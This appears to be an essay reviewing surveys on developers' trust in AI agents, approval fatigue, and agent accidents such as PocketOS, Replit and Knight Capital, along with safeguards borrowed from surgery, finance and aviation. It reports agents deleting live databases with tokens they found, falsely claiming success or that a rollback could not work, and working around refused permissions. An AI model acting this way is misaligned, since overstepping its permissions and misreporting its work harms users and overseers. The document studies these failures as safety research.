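Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models rated 1,535 answers from 448 developers on a five-level scale of autonomy, and two researchers who coded a sample by hand closely agreed with the models' ratings. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most produce work that needed the developer's approval before taking effect. Another 10% left the developer only an optional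 veto, and 16% accepted full automation.

The developers also rated how accountable they felt for each task. The more accountable they felt, the less willing they were to let AI produce the work instead of just making suggestions. One said that approving a change "puts my name on it". The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in felt accountability multiplied the odds of letting AI do the work by 0.82, which would lower a 50% chance to about 45%.

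Accountability did not reliably predict the overall level of autonomy developers accepted, or whether they would give up required approval. The estimate for giving up approval was 0.91, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.09, so a similar effect may exist there. Developers were understandably somewhat more willing to give up approval on tasks they found demanding, but people doing demanding tasks may have the least attention to spare for watching an agent.

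Developers accepted more AI autonomy for testing and review than for writing code, and less for design and planning. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers see design decisions as hard to reverse, and one developer warned that a design mistake could derail a whole project. But the survey had no question about reversibility, and developers also said that AI lacked the judgement for such work.

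These answers describe what developers would accept. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about agents they already used. The pilot described autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but participants found these hard to interpret, so the final survey used a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

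Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received. Most submissions came through social media and referrals, with $6 offered for a valid response. Some of those discarded were duplicates, failed attention checks or came from self-declared bots, but the largest group, 251, had been completed too quickly. Completion times formed two clusters, which the researchers separated at 13 minutes. One of the last responses they removed contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The screening may have removed some honest people who read quickly and kept some fraudulent respondents who took their time. However, the main results were in the same direction among the 79 people recruited through Prolific, a paid survey platform, none of whom had finished too quickly.

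As at Microsoft, developers gave agents little autonomy in planning and a lot in testing. About 34% gave agents high autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing. Yet the kind of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities. Some of the difference between developers may also come from how they use a rating scale, since two people can rate the same level of autonomy as 3 and 4.

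The Microsoft results were similar. Together, all the factors the researchers measured, including task type, accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted, and other differences between developers accounted for a further 42%.

These findings don't prove that developers ignore the stakes, because an activity such as testing can include both harmless and destructive actions. They do mean that two clerks using the same agent might give it very different latitude over the same payments, even though a mistaken payment would be equally hard to recover in either case. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on permissions together, which is sensible even if the exact percentages are uncertain.

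### Checking the work but not the actions

About half of the developers in this survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 61% includes anyone who was lax about at least one of seven types of action. Across the whole sample, the share who were lax about any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be reasonable. Even so, careful code review is a poor guide to how carefully someone approves actions.

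Code reviewers usually read a *diff*, a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Suppose an agent fixing a bug opens a file containing the database password, sends the password to an outside website in an error report, deletes a table of customer data to start afresh, and then corrects three lines of code. The diff contains only those three lines, which may be correct.

The timing differs too. The reviewer can still reject the code because nobody has released it, but by then the password has leaked and the table is gone. An accounts clerk has the same problem if she checks the amount on a queued payment but can't see that the agent emailed the supplier's prices to a competitor while preparing it. She needs a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

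Developers who gave agents more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. Since 64% of the whole sample often approved some type of action without close review, at least 27% must have done both.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

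Learning about incidents does not necessarily make people careless. Some developers may have learned about them because their own hasty approvals caused trouble, and people who tick many boxes in one question tend to tick many in the next. When Skitka randomly assigned students to a lesson about automation errors, those who received it followed fewer wrong instructions.

### Fatigue and deadlines

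Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked why people stop reading permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. A third of those who answered the survey's permission questions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found reading every request exhausting, and another had too many to read them all. A third interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver some work, he would let the agent generate it, test that it ran and ship it without reading anything.

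These accounts are more direct evidence of approval fatigue than a high approval rate is, because people are describing a change in their own attention. But some of that change comes from experience rather than fatigue, since someone who has seen fifty harmless requests to read the same folder has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

How careful respondents said they were depended on the question. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The survey skipped the permission questions for the eight of 115 respondents who had not noticed agents asking for permission. If some of them had turned the requests off, those questions missed people who gave agents the most latitude.

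Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since users may keep approving because they are tired or facing a deadline. If a finance manager approves 200 payments unread in the last week of the year, such software would treat those approvals as her preference and give the agent permanent authority.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had meant to set. If a clerk refuses to let an agent open the salary file, she probably does not want it to work out the same figures from payroll emails. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach.

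### What would earn an agent more latitude

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and, separately, what one thing they would fix or add. Both questions were open-ended, and an answer could fall into several categories.

| What developers wanted | To grant more autonomy (175 answers) | The one thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| *Reliable*: gets the work right and checks it | 66% | 60% |
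| *Observable*: shows what it does and why | 35% | 13% |
| *Bounded*: keeps within permissions and safeguards | 34% | 11% |
| *Reversible*: people can limit or undo its mistakes | 19% | 8% |

At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of the answers about autonomy, though the paper sometimes makes it sound as if most developers wanted all three. The developer who supplied the three words wanted an agent that could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

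Reversibility came last in both columns. The 90 people who answered both questions mentioned limits and visibility more often when asked about autonomy, but they did not reliably mention reversibility more often. This is only weak evidence that people think of undo as a condition for granting latitude. But people mainly answer an open question with what comes to mind, and programmers may take undo for granted because they already keep old versions of their code.

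The practitioners in the other study did consider whether they could undo an action. One who was wary of deletions relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues propose that a permission prompt should show whether and how people can roll the action back. Actions hard to recover from would carry a stronger warning or need a second confirmation.

This would supply information that most prompts lack, but nobody in the study tried such a prompt. The label would have to be accurate, and *Can You Undo It?* found that some restorations fail in practice. The word "reversible" alone could also reassure people too much. For a queued payment, "anyone can cancel this until 5 p.m. on Friday" would be more useful, because it tells the clerk how long she has to find a mistake.

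In the survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Yan's experiment, at least a third of each group approved an agent's unrequested access to private messages or bank transactions. The two studies involved different people and data, so they do not show that anyone broke their own rule, but it is easier to say "never" in a survey than to refuse an agent in the middle of a task.

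### Preferences beyond software

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. On average they favoured automating 46% of these tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. The share was only 17% in arts, design and media.

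Workers also rated how much each task should involve a person, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the agent needs continuous human involvement). An equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the occupations. Workers wanted more human involvement than AI specialists considered necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%.

Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human control, but the question was how much collaboration the worker and the AI system would *need* to complete the task effectively. A worker who answered "considerable" may have wanted to stay in charge or may have doubted that the system could do the task alone. The specialists might have been overconfident, and they often disagreed with one another. Their ratings also describe the agents of early 2025, so the gap may differ now.

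The question about automation has the opposite limitation. Workers said how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do the task completely. Their answers show which work people would like to give up, but the question leaves out the possibility of error, which is the main reason to limit an agent's latitude. An accounts clerk might gladly let a perfect agent handle supplier payments but refuse to let a real one release any.

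Workers' desire for automation also did not match actual AI use. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues think usage records may miss demand among people who were not early adopters of AI. This is likely, but some of the ten occupations may also employ few people, which would keep their share low even if each worker used AI heavily.

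Employees cannot always act on their preferences. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that preference studies mainly examine what workers want AI to do, whereas workers with a deployed system have to operate within the authority and accountability it creates. If an employer buys an agent that releases payments automatically, a clerk who would prefer to approve them cannot, though she may still have to answer for mistaken payments.

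### Counting failures from users' reports

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for failures where an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected, such as exceeding the request or claiming to have done something it had not. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. A language model identified 4,367 posts describing such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types, a classification they call MANDATE.

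The most common type of reported failure, at 15%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The second most common type, at 13%, was an agent that ignored an explicit instruction. Agents took a consequential action without asking in 4% of the reported failures and bypassed a security control in 1%.

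The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the total, but that share does not measure how often agents fail, because someone who posts once may have given an agent a thousand tasks, and many posts do not describe a task at all. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a hand-labelled sample.

Even the ranking of the failures is unreliable, because people are more likely to post about some than others. Mittal and colleagues showed written examples of failures to 73 experienced users of agents and asked whether they had met the same ones. Reddit users had reported endless running 11 times as often as excessive flattery or apology, but 11 of the 17 participants asked about endless running had experienced it, compared with 13 of the 16 asked about flattery or apology. Across all 23 types of failure, the number of Reddit reports was almost unrelated to how many participants recognised the failure.

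People did no better from memory alone. Before seeing the examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure. Together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types, and nobody mentioned the flattery. A survey that asks people to list what has gone wrong will therefore miss failures they would recognise at once.

The answers from the 73 people can't show how often failures happen either, because the respondents were frequent users who volunteered, and they reported whether they had ever encountered a failure, not how many tasks it affected. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a random sample of tasks and a way to find failures that the user had missed. The Reddit collection is better evidence of which kinds of failure occur.

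### Failures that outlast the recovery window

The same 73 people rated how serious each failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. On average, they expected the more serious types to be harder to notice. The correlation across the 23 types was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Bypassing security controls and exposing private information received the highest severity ratings. Asking for permission too often received one of the lowest, and users can easily notice when an agent does this.

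Between 14 and 17 people rated each type, so the position of any one type is uncertain. They imagined how noticeable a failure would be rather than trying to catch one. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had not, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation. People can only report experiencing failures they eventually noticed, which may make those failures seem easier to detect than they are.

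If the pattern is even roughly right, the most serious errors are also the most likely to go unnoticed until it is too late to undo them. A department that relies on averages can then badly underestimate its losses. Suppose an agent's errors cost nothing if people catch them in time. Half are minor errors that cost $200 if missed, and people catch 95% of them in time. The other half are serious errors that cost $20,000 if missed, and people catch only 50% of them in time. A manager who multiplies the average cost of a missed error, $10,100, by the average chance of missing one, 27.5%, will expect to lose about $2,780 per error. The true figure is $5,005, because most of the errors that people miss are the expensive ones.

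A department can respond by lengthening the hold or by finding errors sooner. If an error has the same chance of being found each day and takes ten days to find on average, a five-day hold catches about 39% of errors. Either doubling the hold or halving the average time to find an error raises this to 63%. Finding errors sooner is usually better for payments because it doesn't make honest suppliers wait longer.

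False reports from the agent are especially damaging here because they give people a reason to stop checking. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. If a clerk tells an agent to remove a duplicate payment and it wrongly reports success, she probably won't look again before the money goes out. She can catch the error by checking the payment queue instead of relying on the agent's message.

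Users who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing their instructions to the agent, which made up 36% of the measures they described. This is quick and may often help, but agents ignoring instructions was the second most common failure on Reddit. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Restrictions take more effort to set up, but a limit in the payment tool, for example, still works when the agent ignores its instructions and nobody is monitoring it.

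## Accidents and what could be undone

Users who post about an AI agent's failure seldom say what the agent had permission to do, how long they took to notice the failure, or what they restored afterward. Accident investigators usually try to establish all three. Two official reports on older automation describe people who noticed a failure, or regained control, and still could not recover.

### Knight Capital

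Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm. Its order router, SMARS, sent orders to the stock exchanges without human approval and accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the full amount.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, explains what went wrong on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers in Knight's router but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused the switch that once activated the old code, so the new orders set that code running again. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and had not retested the old code, which now sent orders indefinitely.

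212 customer orders turned into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

Staff could have noticed the error before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and they generally went unread. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, and nothing connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have ended the trading almost immediately.

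In the cost formula for approval gates, noticing an error helps only if people can still undo it. Knight's staff noticed the error quickly, but they searched for the cause while the router kept trading, and they had no rule for when to disconnect it. They then returned the seven servers where the new code was working to the previous version, which is often a sensible response to a faulty release. But incoming orders still carried the reused switch, which activated the old code on those servers too.

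Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight was making over half of the trades, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, its response to incidents and the automatic link between its financial limits and its orders. The SEC order suggests that a second person checking the servers could have averted the failure. The order focuses on missing controls partly because the case was about a rule on trading controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

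Knight's repair after an earlier accident was too narrow. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Air France 447

Automation can also cause trouble by stopping. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, while the captain was on a break.

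According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls raised the nose and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

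The pilots knew at once that they had control. In the first few seconds they had little to undo, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely if they had kept its pitch and engine power near normal cruising values. Recovery became much harder as the stall developed. The BEA found that the two pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. It recommended more practice in manual flying and stall recovery, and European regulators required airlines to replace probes of the type that had iced up.

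The accident fits Bainbridge's warning that operators get the least practice in the situations where they must take over. Likewise, a clerk whose agent stops halfway through a payment run needs to have practised finishing one herself.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

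Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a token, a kind of password for software, that Crane had created for managing web addresses. The agent used the token to delete the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

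Some critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes him as replying, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That may accurately describe his intention, but once the agent could read the file containing the token, its action scope included the live database.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion but could not reverse it himself. The latest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

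Railway later recovered the database. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane also announced the recovery, but his post, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), does not specify whether anything was missing. The trade site Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but this matches Crane's first account, which he wrote before the recovery, so it is probably out of date. Railway's own statement is still the main evidence that all the data was recovered.

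Reports of a 30-hour outage, such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, may also come from a misreading. Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps.

The accounts also conflict on what the agent was told to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports Crane as saying that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". His post contains no such command, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. If the agent was told to clean up, it deleted the wrong thing while doing its task, but if it was told only to get the test version working, deleting any volume was overreach. Crane's post is the better evidence, but it omits the original instruction, so some doubt remains.

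The agent's "confession" does not resolve this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and that he had never asked it to delete anything. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns and may write what will please the user. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published instructions and his own, and found them consistent. The confession is therefore reasonable evidence that the rules existed, but it does not reliably explain why the agent broke them.

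Crane and Railway also disagree about the technical causes:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| **The token** | Every token had full power, with no way to limit it | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
| **The backups** | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate off-site copies |

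They may both be partly right about the token. Abdelwahab describes tokens that work only for one project or one environment, such as the live system, but not one limited to managing web addresses. A token for managing the live system's addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the live database. As for the backups, the recovery shows that a copy survived somewhere, but Crane had no way to find or use it.

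They agree that the command took effect at once. Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used, and now delays the deletion of backups too. This would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane noticed within minutes. It would not help a company that deleted an old archive and did not look for it until the following month.

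### Replit and the deleted inbox

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr counted 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles in the database. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to change it.

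The agent told Lemkin that it had run commands without authorisation and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He later found that the rollback did work, and said so in a post that LatestLY reproduces. His posts about the deletion and the recovery are both dated 18 July. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

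The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. The deletion was fairly easy to reverse, but a user who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data permanently. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, while Fortune leaves open whether the agent had any information about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claims.

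Crane also believed for a time that his recent data was gone, although a copy still existed. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by practising a full restoration before they need one.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy for most apps. Unlike a freeze, which works only if the agent obeys it, the read-only copy prevents the agent from changing live data by that route.

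In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent working on her inbox. By her account on X, she had told it to confirm with her before acting, and it had behaved well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, it began deleting messages in bulk. She noticed as it happened but could not stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was using.

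Yue thought the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. Email services often keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a while, so this kind of deletion can be fairly easy to undo. But an agent with full access to an inbox may also be able to empty the trash. A stop button that worked from her phone would have limited the damage without depending on the agent's memory.

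### A collection of 290 reports

These cases became well known partly because they were dramatic. Zhong and colleagues collected a wider set of 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm yet. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

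Of the reported harms and attacks whose recoverability was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Of the users whose awareness was known, 83% realised at once. Users therefore often lost data even when they noticed promptly, for example because they had no backup. The share who notice at once is probably lower for agents in general, since people cannot report damage they have not noticed.

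The researchers also looked for causes in all 290 reports. They distinguished the AI model from its *harness*, the software that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to block dangerous ones.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main causes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions from an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
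| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

The categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 290. At least 96 reports must involve both the model and the harness, because those two rows alone total 386.

User review was a contributing factor in 105 reports, but in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval and did not review each action. The figures do not show how many of those users would have refused the harmful action if the agent had asked, and Yan's participants often approved overreach when asked.

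Stricter rules can also lead people to remove protection. One user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A setting that allowed deletion only in the folder of duplicates would have let the work continue with much less at risk.

### Faulty judgement or excessive permissions?

An article on the legal site Mondaq blames poor governance, rather than the AI, for what happened at PocketOS. It cites a token with too much power, backups kept beside the live data, and the lack of both a confirmation step and required approval for irreversible actions. The article calls the deletion command "unauthenticated", but Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system checked the token and found it valid. This correction strengthens the article's argument, because the valid token gave the agent authority it should never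 have had.

Knight's losses support the same argument. Its router followed fixed code and did not check whether the trades were sensible. A working limit on the firm's total positions could have contained the damage, whatever had caused the extra orders.

The agent's judgement still matters. If the agent at PocketOS had asked for help with the login problem, the powerful token would have caused no harm that day. Of the 290 reports, 130 involve a wrong action by the model, including cases where an agent deleted files that a user had asked it to archive or rename. Zhong and colleagues also attribute 28 reports to instructions that had dropped out of the agent's working memory, as Yue believed hers had. A model with better judgement might avoid some of those errors, although it cannot follow instructions it has lost.

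More reports involve the harness than the model, but this does not show that harnesses cause more accidents. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, where people commonly report software faults to the developers who can fix them. A developer who finds that a safeguard is easy to bypass can report it before it causes harm, and these totals include the 83 reports of weaknesses.

Better judgement by the agent or narrower permissions could each have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but permissions are much easier to verify, which is a strong reason to restrict them first. A company can test in a minute whether a token can delete the live database. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous choice in fewer than one task in 10,000, the company would have to watch it complete about 30,000 representative tasks without making one.

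Restricting permissions cannot solve the whole problem, because some jobs require dangerous ones. An accounts agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money. A limit on total spending can keep the agent from emptying the account, but the agent still needs good judgement, or someone checking its work, to avoid paying the wrong supplier within that limit.

### The accidents that did not happen

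These cases cannot show how often agents cause accidents, because nobody knows how many agents had access to a similar token and never misused it. The 290 reports cannot give a rate either. They include 97 about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but the difference could reflect how many users each tool had, how much latitude they gave the agents, or where they chose to complain.

Accident reports also omit most of the times a safeguard worked. Suppose agents propose 1,000 harmful actions. Users review 900 of them and stop 810, while the other 100 go ahead under automatic approval. This results in 190 accidents, and in 90 of them, or 47%, a person approved the action. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that human review was nearly useless, even though it stopped 90% of the harmful actions that users reviewed.

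It is just as hard to tell from an accident which safeguard would have been enough. At PocketOS, a narrower token might have prevented the deletion, a delay would have given Crane time to cancel it, and a separate backup that he could restore himself would have let him repair most of the damage. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete on its own, but this works only if the person who receives the request understands it and refuses. Some safeguards also do not help with other kinds of accidents. Delaying a deletion, for example, does not prevent leaked secrets, which made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified.

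Engineers could compare the safeguards more fairly by recreating an accident on a copy of the system and turning on one safeguard at a time. They would need to repeat each test many times, because an agent may act differently each time.

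## Professional procedures and laws

Companies deciding how to supervise an AI agent can learn from professions that have long worked with hard-to-undo actions. These professions put their checks at different points. Surgical teams pause to check before they cut. Software engineers try a change on a few users first, stockbrokers' computers block orders above a limit, and some fighter aircraft take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

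### A pause before the incision

The World Health Organization's *Surgical Safety Checklist* (2008) has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the incision, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body. They also discuss what could go wrong, and check whether the patient needed antibiotics and got them within the past hour.

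A surgeon can't undo an incision in the wrong knee, and in most operations a minute's delay does almost no harm, so it makes sense to check first. Because the whole team stops for the check, a junior nurse who has noticed a discrepancy can mention it without interrupting the surgeon.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison in 101 hospitals.

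| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (about 7,700 patients) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (about 216,000 operations) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by 9%, with a confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The checklist may have helped a little there, but the data rule out a reduction close to half.

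The earlier study had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were watching them, so some of its improvement may have had other causes. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thought the most likely explanation was that teams had not really used it. The hospitals may also have been doing most of the checklist's steps before they adopted it. Nobody observed the operations, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

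A later trial suggests that the checklist can work when hospitals introduce it carefully. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

An approval gate can fail in the same way the checklist may have failed in Ontario. A finance manager can tick "payee checked" on 200 payments without checking any of them. If a clerk reads out each account number while the manager compares it with the supplier's file, they at least have to do the check to record it. That would be far too slow for every payment but reasonable for the few that the department could never recover.

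### A small release first

Software engineers can often restore the previous version, so they can accept finding some errors after a release. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book about how Google runs its services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. It recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling back safely.

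In a *canary release*, engineers first send the new version to a small share of users and compare its error rate with the old version's. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a minute, a new version fails one request in five, and the engineers take ten minutes to notice and restore the old one. If they had released it to everyone, 200,000 requests would fail, compared with 10,000 if they had released it to 5% of users. Rarer faults take longer to detect with so few users, so engineers have to balance exposing fewer users against finding faults sooner.

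Google's engineers argue for automating these steps partly because repetitive work makes people tired and inattentive, which is also a reason to doubt approval gates. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) found that software teams that needed approval from a manager or an outside board released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service, but their changes failed no less often. These are correlations from surveys, and firms with fragile systems may be more likely to require approval. The book still recommends that a colleague on the team review each change, so staged release replaces only some of the checking done before release.

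Recovery can be slow even when a faulty change is withdrawn quickly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike has since begun to release updates of this kind in stages.

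Write staging keeps a whole change provisional, whereas a staged release puts a small part of it into effect first. An accounts department that has changed its agent's payment template could pay ten suppliers on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, once the first ten have confirmed receipt. This would expose a fault in the template, because the fault would affect nearly every payment. It would do little against a fake invoice, because a fake invoice affects only its own payment, which is just as likely to be among Tuesday's.

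### Limits before a trade and cancellation after it

A broker's computer can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to read one. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, therefore requires brokers to apply automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose position limit was not connected to its order router.

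People make their decisions earlier, when they set the limits. The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. The chief executive therefore answers for whether the limits are sensible, which a person has time to consider, and not for millions of separate orders. But a badly chosen limit will let through every bad order that falls below it.

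Exchanges can also cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade. Under rules they adopted after a sudden market crash in 2010, a broker generally has 30 minutes to request a review, and the exchange usually decides within another 30. During normal hours, an exchange can cancel a trade in a single stock only if the price was wrong by at least 10% for a stock trading at up to $25, 5% for one between $25 and $50, and 3% for one above $50. If a broker meant to sell a $40 stock but bought it at $41, the trade stands even if the mistake is obvious, because the price is off by less than 5%.

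The rule depends on price because cancelling a trade also affects the other party. Someone who sold shares to the broker may have spent the proceeds on other shares within seconds, and cancelling the sale would leave her with a position she never wanted. With a short deadline and a published threshold, she can know when to rely on the sale. The threshold is higher when a mistake affects many stocks, and exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks after Knight's accident. They have since narrowed the grounds for cancellation during normal hours, because automatic price bands now prevent most trades far from the current price.

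### Taking control from a pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the earlier example of adaptive automation, continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has only a second or two left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

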